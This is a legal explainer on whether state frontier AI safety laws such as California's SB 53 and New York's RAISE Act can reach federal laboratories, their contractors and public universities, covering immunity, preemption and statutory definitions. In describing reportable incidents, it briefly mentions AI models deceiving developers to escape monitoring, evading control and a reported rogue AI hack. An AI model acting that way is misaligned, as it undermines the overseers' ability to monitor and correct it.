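# Can state frontier AI laws reach federal computers? Intergovernmental immunity, contractor-run laboratories and public universities

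## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and why does federal compute raise a problem?

State frontier AI laws place safety and reporting duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Legislators had private AI companies in mind, but the federal government also owns large research computers, some of them in these states, and has begun to build AI models on them. The US Constitution bars a state from regulating the federal government unless Congress consents. But contractors run most of the laboratories that house those computers, and some of the contractors are universities or include them.

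California's SB 53 begins to apply when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a national laboratory in California trained such a model, could the state require it to publish a safety framework and report dangerous incidents? No court appears to have ruled on this. The answer depends partly on what the state laws require and of whom, and partly on how far the federal government's immunity extends to the contractors that run its laboratories.

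### The three measures

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed both chambers of the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It remains a useful comparison because it was stricter than its successors and was the only one to place duties on the people who run large computers.

The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model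 that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The duties for computer operators applied to any "computing cluster" with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources. Because these duties fell on whoever operated the cluster, a laboratory that trained no models itself could have faced them when it lent computing time to others, if the bill covered the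 laboratory at all.

SB 53 dropped the operator duties, the audits and the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Its purpose is largely to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives government bodies some means of checking the disclosures.

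The law has two tiers, and the difference matters for a laboratory. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. That is a model above 10^26 operations which is also trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must:

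- publish a short transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to third parties
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from retaliating against safety staff who disclose serious dangers or violations.

A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with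 the reasons for it, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

In the California example, the state could therefore demand incident reports from any frontier developer, but a framework only from a large one. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A laboratory operator below the revenue threshold would have to report incidents, but the Attorney General could not fine it for failing to do so. A safety employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

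Reportable incidents are a narrow class. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" does not count. Theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so copying a model from a laboratory's computer would not by itself require a report. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable without any injury, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had already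 failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with legislators (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the original article with one modelled closely on SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Both states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports.

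The two laws still differ in several ways. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower provisions. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, while SB 53 has no such exemption. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster notes that it may reach developers outside California.

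New York also requires something close to registration. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the developer, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. This is the only duty in either law that is a condition on doing the work at all, so it would be especially awkward to impose on anyone carrying out a federal program. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

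| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Effective 1 January 2027 |
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute* | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, customer checks by cluster operators | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, disclosure statement |
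| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services** | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services** |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the Financial Services office for disclosure statements |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; for cluster operators $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million in total | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

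\* A lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million applied to fine-tuning an existing covered model.
\** Reports are due to an appropriate authority within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The later laws set much lower penalties than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, the developer of even the smallest covered model could have faced a fine of about $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of how much the model cost to train, and applies them only to large developers.

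States are still adding duties. Illinois, which has two national laboratories, enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. California passed two AI auditing laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, but Moses points out that neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches. Some of what the 2024 veto blocked could therefore return.

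### Four legal terms

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. It is the basis for two separate limits on the states. Intergovernmental immunity prevents a state from regulating the federal government directly, or from discriminating against it or those who deal with it. Preemption displaces a state law that conflicts with a valid federal law or enters a field that federal law occupies. Sovereign immunity, a different kind of protection, shields a government from lawsuits to which it has not consented.

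To see how they differ, suppose a state law requires anyone who runs a large data center to report every fire to the state within a day.

- The state sends its demand to the Department of Energy, for a hall that the Department's own employees run. Intergovernmental immunity defeats the demand, even if Congress has never passed a law about fires in computer halls.
- The state sends the same demand to a private company with no federal ties, but a federal statute provides that such reports go to a federal office and nowhere else. The company can rely on preemption. It has no intergovernmental immunity, because it is not the government and does no work for it.
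- Smoke from the federal hall damages a neighbour's house, and the neighbour sues the Department. Sovereign immunity blocks the suit unless Congress has consented to suits of that kind, as it has for many claims of negligence.

Congress can let people sue a federal agency for negligence without making the agency follow state reporting rules. For the agency to come under state regulation, Congress must pass a waiver, which is a statute that clearly accepts that regulation.

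The example leaves out the most common arrangement at federal laboratories, in which the government owns the hall and a contractor runs it.

### Who runs a federal laboratory

At some federal sites, civil servants operate the computers, and a state order addressed to them is an order to the United States. Only one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is run this way. Outside organisations run the other 16 under management and operating contracts. The operator may be a university, a nonprofit, a company, or a joint venture that several of these have formed to run the laboratory.

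Under a management and operating contract, unlike an ordinary purchase of services, the contractor runs a whole site on the government's behalf. Federal purchasing rules reserve these contracts for research or production sites that the government owns or controls and that mainly serve one or more of an agency's major programs. The arrangement divides the laboratory roughly as follows.

The government owns the equipment, including the computers, and usually the buildings and land. It generally also owns any new equipment the contractor buys with contract money.

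The Department chooses the programs, sets the budget, approves the work, and keeps an office of federal employees at or near the site to oversee performance. The contractor decides how to carry out the work from day to day.

The Department bears most of the cost, since it reimburses the contractor's allowable expenses and normally pays a fee on top. The federal government would therefore tend to pay for complying with a state AI law, including the staff time to write a framework. Fines are an exception, because federal cost rules generally require the contractor to pay penalties for breaking state law, unless the violation resulted from the contract's terms or from written instructions by the federal official in charge of the contract.

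The scientists who would train a model are employees of the contractor, not civil servants. If the Department gives the contract to a new operator, most of them stay at the laboratory and work for the new operator.

This division makes it hard to say whom a state would be regulating. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively, and then to do what the framework describes. At a laboratory, the contractor's employees might train the model while federal officials decide whether to use it, and for what. A state that held the contractor to its framework could therefore constrain the officials' decision. But the contractor is a separate legal body with its own staff and its own profits or mission, and a rule about incident reports might affect only how it runs its business.

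SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether reimbursement for running a government laboratory would count towards the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. The larger laboratories each spend well over that amount a year, nearly all of it federal money. A university or company with substantial other income might exceed the threshold even without the reimbursement, but a joint venture that only runs a laboratory might not.

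### What the government plans to train

The main federal program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by linking federal supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI systems, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) describes coordination across all 17 national laboratories, with a shared American Science and Security Platform to connect their computers, data and models.

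The Genesis Mission executive order provides for training scientific foundation models and AI agents on federal datasets, according to a summary in Briefly's *White House launches Genesis Mission to spur AI with federal assets*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* announced more than $320 million for work that includes a cloud computing environment and a Transformational AI Model Consortium. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported at least $800 million in further commitments from outside partners, including computing credits and access to the partners' foundation models. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reports that the Department and its laboratories lead 87 Genesis projects, and that researchers on the program receive access to advanced models and the Department's supercomputers.

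None of these announcements mentions a training run above 10^26 operations. Such a run is possible but would be a major commitment. An "exascale" computer, which performs 10^18 operations per second, would need just over three years. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, at which the same machine may be ten or more times faster. At ten times the speed, the run would occupy the whole computer for about four months, and federal scientists normally share these machines among many projects. Larger computers would need less time.

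To count as a frontier model under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a Genesis model must also be designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. A model that only predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor would fall outside both laws, however much computing power it used. A general scientific assistant that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments would be much closer to the definition.

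The laws are less clear about a laboratory that adapts a partner's model and trains none from scratch. Both count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning when they measure a model, which suggests that an adapted version of a commercial frontier model is itself a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The more natural reading is that a laboratory that adds a small amount of training to a company's model does not become a frontier developer, and the company remains one.

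Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the Department already gives scientists time on its flagship supercomputers to train models. If an AI company used such time to train its own frontier model, SB 53 would treat the company as the developer because it did the training. The laboratory would have no duties under the law merely for supplying the computer.

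## Do the laws, as written, cover government bodies at all?

A court will consider whether SB 53 covers federal computers before it considers whether the Constitution allows California to regulate them. Courts usually decide a case on the wording of a statute if they can, without ruling on the constitutional question. If a law does not cover federal agencies, they need no immunity from it.

As written, all three measures almost certainly exclude federal agencies. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act exclude them through their definitions, and SB 53 probably does so by not mentioning them. All three cover private contractors, including those that run federal laboratories. Each also makes some allowance for federal work, but these allowances are narrower than they first appear.

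### The definition of "person"

The main duties fall on developers and, under SB 1047, on operators of computing clusters, each of which must be a "person". The text of SB 1047 in AGORA defines a person as an individual or one of a series of private bodies, including partnerships, joint ventures, corporations and limited liability companies. The last item is "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert", and the word "other" means that the bodies listed before it must also be nongovernmental. The definition therefore excludes the Department of Energy and any corporation that the federal government owns, even though "corporation" is on the list.

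The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the phrase was in the bill by June 2024 but does not explain it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, word for word.

The developer is more naturally read as the organisation that carries out a training run than as the civil servant who directs it. A state might try to treat the civil servant as the developer, because the list also includes individuals, but that reading would also make every engineer who trains a model at OpenAI a frontier developer with a personal duty to publish transparency reports.

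SB 53 has no definition of "person", although the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) uses the word to define both "affiliate" and "frontier developer". Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, so a state lawyer could argue that he left out "nongovernmental" on purpose. But SB 53 omits the whole definition, not just that word, and other evidence suggests that legislators had private companies in mind:

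- The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to "industry actors" and to the burden on smaller companies behind the frontier.
- The clause on federal contracts describes a contract between "a federal government entity and a frontier developer", as if these were always different parties.
- Wiener's own statement describes the bill as applying only to "AI companies", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members.

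Wiener's statement deserves limited weight because it is a better guide to what he intended than to what the final text means. It describes a power for the Attorney General to adjust the bill's scope, but legislators had removed that power by the time the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprinted the statement for the final vote.

### How courts read a silent statute

Courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government unless the statute indicates otherwise. The US Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), holding that a state agency was not a "person" whom a private whistleblower could sue under the federal False Claims Act. But SB 53 is a state statute, so a court would look first to California's version of the rule.

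In California, general words in a statute do not cover government bodies if covering them would infringe sovereign powers. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006). Students and parents alleged that charter schools offering distance learning had collected state money without providing proper teaching and supplies. They sued the schools, the organisations that ran them and the school districts that had granted their charters. One question was whether each defendant was a "person" under California's False Claims Act, which listed various private bodies but no public ones.

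The court held that the school districts were not persons, partly because the act's triple damages and penalties could have harmed their ability to provide public education. It also explained that the rule helps only when the legislature's intent is unclear. In *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024), the same court again read general language to exclude a public body, holding that state rules on meal and rest breaks did not bind a public hospital authority.

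The rule in *Wells* protects California's public bodies from accidental interference by the state's own legislature, so it does not fit a federal agency perfectly. The better view is that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a federal agency. If the legislature must speak clearly to bind the school districts it created, it should have to speak at least as clearly to bind a government over which it has no authority. A state lawyer could argue that the reason for the rule is missing because the Department of Energy exercises none of California's powers. But California courts also prefer to read statutes to avoid serious constitutional problems, and a state duty on a federal agency would raise one.

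An older case, *United States v. Fox* (1876), is closer to the point. A man had left land in New York to the United States, but state law allowed such gifts only to natural persons and certain corporations. The US Supreme Court held that "person" in this kind of state statute did not include the federal government unless the statute expressly defined it that way. The case concerned a right to receive property rather than a duty to file reports, but a court that would not read the word broadly to give the government a benefit is unlikely to do so to impose a burden.

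SB 53 therefore probably requires nothing of the Department of Energy when its own employees train a model. California could remove the remaining doubt by adopting New York's definition.

### Why contractors are still covered

Most laboratory operators are limited liability companies, nonprofit corporations or universities. New York's list names limited liability companies and is broad enough to cover any private organisation. "Nongovernmental" describes the organisation, not its work, so a private company remains nongovernmental even if all its money comes from the Department. A public university is harder to classify because it belongs to a state.

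*Wells* supports the same conclusion for SB 53. Charter schools were part of California's public school system, and the state paid for them. The court still held that the charter schools and the nonprofits that ran them were "persons", because the operators were separate from the districts and ran the schools with considerable freedom. A laboratory contractor is also a separate body that does public work with public money. The contractor could try to distinguish *Wells* by pointing out that the Department controls its work more closely than a school district controls a charter school.

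The definition of a developer also suggests that, at a contractor-operated laboratory, the developer is the contractor. An early version of SB 1047 covered anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model. In June 2024 the Assembly committee replaced this with a definition based on who trains the model, to focus on those in a position to comply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also define a developer this way. The government might own the laboratory's finished model, but the contractor's employees would train it.

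SB 53 does not exempt national laboratories from any of its requirements, though California's legislators knew the laboratories existed. The law makes laboratory representatives eligible for the consortium that will plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster.

The laws apply to whoever trains a model, which leaves a gap when civil servants train one and a company later sells it. The agency does not count as a person under the laws, and the company selling the model did not train it. Under SB 1047, the company would have become a developer only if it had fine-tuned the model above the bill's thresholds. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company that made only small changes would probably have no duties as a developer. The model could then reach the public without anyone having to publish a transparency report.

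### What the federal carve-outs leave covered

The allowances for federal work matter mainly to contractors and AI companies, because the laws do not cover agencies anyway. These allowances differ considerably between the three measures.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from lawful federal activity | No exclusion | Excluded from catastrophic risk | Excluded from catastrophic risk |
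| Strict conflict with a federal contract | Developer duties give way, but only for uses under the contract | The whole act gives way | No clause |
| Preemption by federal law | Gives way | Gives way | No clause |
| Redaction for national security | No express ground, but redaction allowed for public safety and for information confidential under federal law | Allowed in published documents | Allowed in published documents |
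| Federal incident reporting as a substitute | None | Yes, if the state designates a federal standard | Yes, if the state designates a federal standard, with copies to the state |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exclusion among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns, but does not specify which concern.

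The exclusion removes a kind of risk from the law, and not a developer or a model. Suppose the military uses a company's model in a lawful cyber operation. The company does not have to treat the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk, but it must still consider whether a terrorist could use the same model to make a weapon. Some duties do not depend on catastrophic risk at all, so the exclusion leaves them untouched. A developer must still:

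- publish the basic transparency report, which covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses
- report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury
- report a loss of control that causes death or injury.

It is unclear whether a contractor's work counts as activity "of the federal government". A laboratory operator would say that it does, because the Department chooses the work and pays for it. California could reply that the legislature mentioned federal contracts elsewhere in SB 53 and would have mentioned them here if it had meant to include contractors. Even if the operator won that argument, the exclusion would apply only if the risk came from the lawful activity itself. If a model escaped its operators' control during authorised research, the danger would arguably come from the escape rather than the lawful research.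 A state might also have to decide whether a federal activity was lawful.

SB 53's contract clause goes further, because it can displace any duty in the act. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. The legislature did not define "strictly", but the most natural reading is that the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract. For example, if a contract forbids a company to show test results to anyone outside the agency, the company cannot also send California a summary of them. A contract that only makes compliance slower or more expensive does not create a strict conflict. When there is a conflict, the company is excused only from the duties that the contract prevents it from performing.

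Whether the clause applies also depends on who signed the contract. An AI company that trains a model for a laboratory under a subcontract usually contracts with the laboratory's operator, not with the Department. Read literally, the clause does not apply to secrecy terms in that subcontract. An informal request from a federal official would not trigger the clause either, unless the company's contract required it to follow such requests.

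SB 1047's version, in section 22603(j), was narrower because it applied only to the developer duties in that section. A contractor that ran a large computing cluster would still have had to collect its customers' details and give the records to the Attorney General on request, even if its federal contract prohibited this. The section's duties would also have applied to any use not covered by a federal contract, even if a federal entity had already developed, trained or used the model. Legislators added the clause after June 2024, so the committee's analysis from that month does not explain it.

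New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has no exception for conflicting federal contracts. Its only exceptions are for academic research at colleges and universities and for Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and its associated institute. A company whose federal contract requires secrecy would therefore have a statutory excuse in California but not in New York.

The missing preemption clause matters much less. Valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law whether or not the state law acknowledges it.

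A company in New York could still redact its published documents. Both laws allow developers to remove material where necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The power to redact covers only what a developer publishes. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go privately to a state office, and neither law provides for redacting them. For a laboratory that does classified research, these private reports could cause more trouble than the public ones. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and limit which officials can see reports about internal use, but a state's confidentiality rules do not authorise a contractor to send it classified information. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade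 groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries required by SB 53.

Both laws also allow a federal reporting system to replace the state's. The state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has incident reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but it violates the state law if it fails to meet that standard. California does not require the developer to report to the state as well, but New York requires copies.

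### Example – a federal contract followed by a commercial sale

A company with annual revenues above $500 million trains a frontier model for a federal agency. The contract does not mention publication or reporting to states. After delivering the model, the company decides to sell it commercially.

1. When training begins, the company becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53. It must have a published framework that applies to the model. The contract does not forbid this, so there is no strict conflict.
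2. When the company delivers the model, it makes the model available to a third party for use, which SB 53 calls deployment. It must publish a transparency report, unless the main purpose of the delivery is to develop or evaluate the model. It can leave out risks from the agency's lawful activity, and it can redact details to protect national security.
3. When the company sells the model, it must take account of what its customers might do, because their use is not federal activity. If it has substantially modified the model for sale, it must publish a new transparency report. If it sells the same version, the position is less clear, because the duty applies to a "new" model and the company has already deployed this one.

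The company would have had no contract defence under SB 1047 either, and would have faced the bill's stricter duties from the start. The RAISE Act would have the same results as SB 53 if any of the development, deployment or operation took place in New York. The company would also have to file New York's disclosure statement.

The three measures have different effects if the contract forbids the company to disclose its test results even after delivery. SB 53 would not apply to those results, and arguably still would not after the commercial sale, because the ban would still be a term of the contract. SB 1047 would have required the company to comply for the commercial release, which was outside the contract. The RAISE Act would apply at both stages, and the company could redact its published documents only on grounds the act allows, such as national security or trade secrets.

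### The revenue test and the penalties

The $500 million revenue test is further evidence that legislators were not thinking about agencies. Congress gives the Department of Energy tens of billions of dollars a year, but an appropriation is not revenue in the ordinary business sense. The test also counts the revenues of affiliates, meaning persons under common control. If federal agencies were persons, they would arguably all be affiliates of one another, and the government's tax receipts might count towards the total. Even the smallest federal research office would then meet the revenue test for a large frontier developer. If appropriations and taxes did not count, even the Department of Energy might fall below $500 million.

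Legislators designed the test for companies. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September 2025 version, amendments added the test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The Assembly committee's later analysis instead describes the change as an increase from $100 million, made in response to opposition.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened, which warned that tests based on a whole company could miss small but important developers and cover large companies from other industries that were only exploring AI.

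The second warning matters for laboratory contractors. An engineering company with billions of dollars in construction revenue could count as a large frontier developer because of one model it trained at a laboratory. A joint venture formed to run a laboratory might also count if one member controls it and has enough revenue. If no member controls the venture alone, the members' revenues might not count. Two laboratories that train similar models could therefore have different duties because their operators are owned differently.

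SB 53 draws the same line for civil penalties, which only large frontier developers can face. None of the California analyses explains why, but the bill's history suggests a reason. In the 2 September version, the publication and incident reporting duties applied only to large developers. Amendments three days later extended some of those duties to smaller developers but still limited the penalties to large ones. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, another change that the committee attributes to opposition.

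SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a court order against any developer that violated it, whatever the developer's revenue. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no equivalent power. If a laboratory operator is below SB 53's revenue threshold, a dispute over federal immunity is therefore more likely to begin with a whistleblower's lawsuit than with one from the state.

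## Why can a state not regulate a federal agency?

SB 53 probably does not cover federal agencies as written, but California could amend it to name them. The amendment would almost certainly fail in court, because no federal statute appears to waive the government's immunity from state regulation of its AI work.

The Constitution does not spell out this immunity. The Supreme Court developed it over two centuries, in cases about a bank, a mail truck, bags of fertilizer and pollution permits.

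### From a bank tax to pollution permits

In 1818 Maryland taxed banks that operated in the state without a charter from its legislature. The tax applied to the Baltimore branch of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered two years earlier. The branch could either print its notes on stamped paper bought from the state or pay $15,000 a year. Its cashier, James McCulloch, issued notes without doing either and was sued for penalties.

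In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress had the power to create the Second Bank of the United States and that Maryland could not tax its operations. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". A state that could impose a small tax on a federal institution could also impose a ruinous one, and Marshall thought judges were unfit to decide when a tax was too high. Maryland could still tax the bank's land and buildings in the same way as other real estate in the state.

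*Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) applied the same idea to regulation. Maryland had convicted a Post Office employee of driving a government mail truck without a state licence, which required a competence test and a $3 fee. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state could not make federal employees stop work until they had satisfied a state official that they were competent and paid for permission to continue. The Post Office had already decided that the man was fit to drive, and Maryland was adding its own qualification.

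Holmes did not exempt federal employees from all state law. He suggested that they might have to follow general rules that affected their work only incidentally, such as a rule on how to turn at street corners. That suggestion is now the best starting point for a state that wants to regulate a federal agency.

In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not collect an inspection fee on fertilizer that a federal program gave farmers to conserve their soil. Florida charged the fee on fertilizer distributed in the state and required proof of payment on each bag. When the federal government did not pay, the state's commissioner of agriculture ordered it to stop distribution. The Court ruled against Florida because the fee was a charge on the United States itself, payable before the government could carry out one of its functions. It did so even though it accepted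 that the inspections protected buyers from fraud.

In two cases decided on the same day in 1976, Congress had agreed to some state regulation, and the Court had to decide how much.

States can regulate federal activities only to the extent that Congress has clearly said so. In *Hancock v. Train*, Kentucky wanted federal sites that polluted the air to obtain state permits. The sites included Army bases, Tennessee Valley Authority power plants and an Atomic Energy Commission plant. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to comply with state "requirements" on air pollution to the same extent as anyone else. The Court held that the sites had to meet Kentucky's emission limits but did not need its permits. Kentucky argued that it could not enforce the limits properly without permits, and the Court replied in effect that Congress could fix this if it wished.

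*EPA v. California* reached the same result for water pollution. California and Washington wanted federal facilities to get state permits before discharging waste into rivers and other waters. The Court again found that Congress had not clearly required this, so the facilities had to meet the pollution standards but could get their permits from the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Congress amended both statutes the following year to require federal facilities to follow state permit procedures.

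These two cases show how strict the rule is. In each, Congress had passed a statute on the kind of pollution at issue and had told federal facilities to respect state standards, but the facilities still did not have to apply for a permit. A state that wanted to regulate federal AI work would have much less support from Congress.

### The modern test

The Supreme Court stated the current test in *United States v. Washington* (2022), a case about compensation for workers at a nuclear site. A state law is invalid if it regulates the United States directly, or if it discriminates against the federal government or those with whom it deals. The wording comes from an opinion that four justices joined in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990).

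A law that fails either part is invalid. The ban on discrimination matters mostly to contractors, because an agency can usually rely on the ban on direct regulation alone.

A state regulates the federal government directly when it tells the government or its officers how to do the government's work. In *United States of America v. State of California*, Judge Bennett (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that a direct regulation "controls how the government conducts specifically governmental functions". A law can also affect the government without regulating it directly. If California raises the minimum wage, a federal office may pay more for sandwiches, but the state has regulated the sandwich shop rather than the office.

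### Example – California names federal agencies in SB 53

Suppose California amends SB 53 so that "frontier developer" includes any federal agency that trains a frontier model, and "large frontier developer" includes the Department of Energy. Suppose also that the Department's own employees train such a model at a federal site in the state. Four of the law's duties would apply as follows.

SB 53 would require the Department to write and publish a framework for its own models, so California would be deciding what a federal agency must tell the public about a federal program. California would also be setting the grounds on which the agency could withhold information. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect national security, but a federal agency does not need a state's permission to withhold it.

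**Following the framework.** Suppose the Department's framework requires outside experts to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before anyone uses the model. During an epidemic, the Secretary of Energy wants scientists to start using a new model at once. Under the amended law, the Department would have to either wait for the tests or change its framework, publish the change within 30 days and give reasons. California would be adding a condition to the Secretary's decision about when federal scientists may use a federal model, as Maryland in *Johnson* added one to those the Post Office had set for its drivers.

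The state would require the Department to have a framework, specify what it must cover, and turn a statement of federal policy into an obligation under state law. California would probably argue that it controls nothing of substance because the Department writes its own framework, but these requirements would apply regardless of who writes it. Without the amendment, federal officials could depart from their own guidance whenever federal law allowed.

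**Reporting incidents.** The Department would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state would therefore decide who learns about a failure in a federal program, and when, although this duty looks like the lightest of the four because it does not control how the Department trains or uses anything. Federal employees would also have to investigate the incident using the state's definitions and timetable. The Department could report an incident voluntarily, and might have good reasons to, but the state could not compel it to.

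**Paying penalties.** A fine of up to $1 million per violation would be a charge on the United States, as Florida's inspection fee was, and would take money that Congress had provided for other purposes. It would also punish the Department for breaking rules that the state had no power to impose. Even if those rules were valid, California would have to overcome sovereign immunity before it could sue to collect.

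New York would have an even weaker case if it required federal agencies to file its disclosure statement. The Department would have to file and pay before it could start work, so the state would be imposing both a licence requirement, as in *Johnson*, and a fee, as in *Mayo*.

### Why a good purpose or a light burden does not help

Most of the laws in these cases had sensible aims. Maryland's was meant to ensure competent drivers on its roads, Florida's to protect farmers from bad fertilizer, and Kentucky's to make the air cleaner. The Supreme Court did not doubt these aims. Preventing mass casualties would be a more serious reason for a state to regulate federal AI work, but the test depends on whom the law regulates, and the Court has not recognised an exception for serious purposes.

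A state's motives matter no more than its purpose. In *Within Bounds*, the law professor Rubenstein (2026) cites *Davis v. Michigan Department of Treasury* (1989), in which the Supreme Court called the state's interest in a discriminatory tax "simply irrelevant". Rubenstein is concerned with courts that strike down laws because legislators meant to obstruct federal work, but if motives are irrelevant there, good ones should not save an invalid law either. The amendment would still be an order to a federal agency even if California proved that every legislator voted for it out of concern for public safety.

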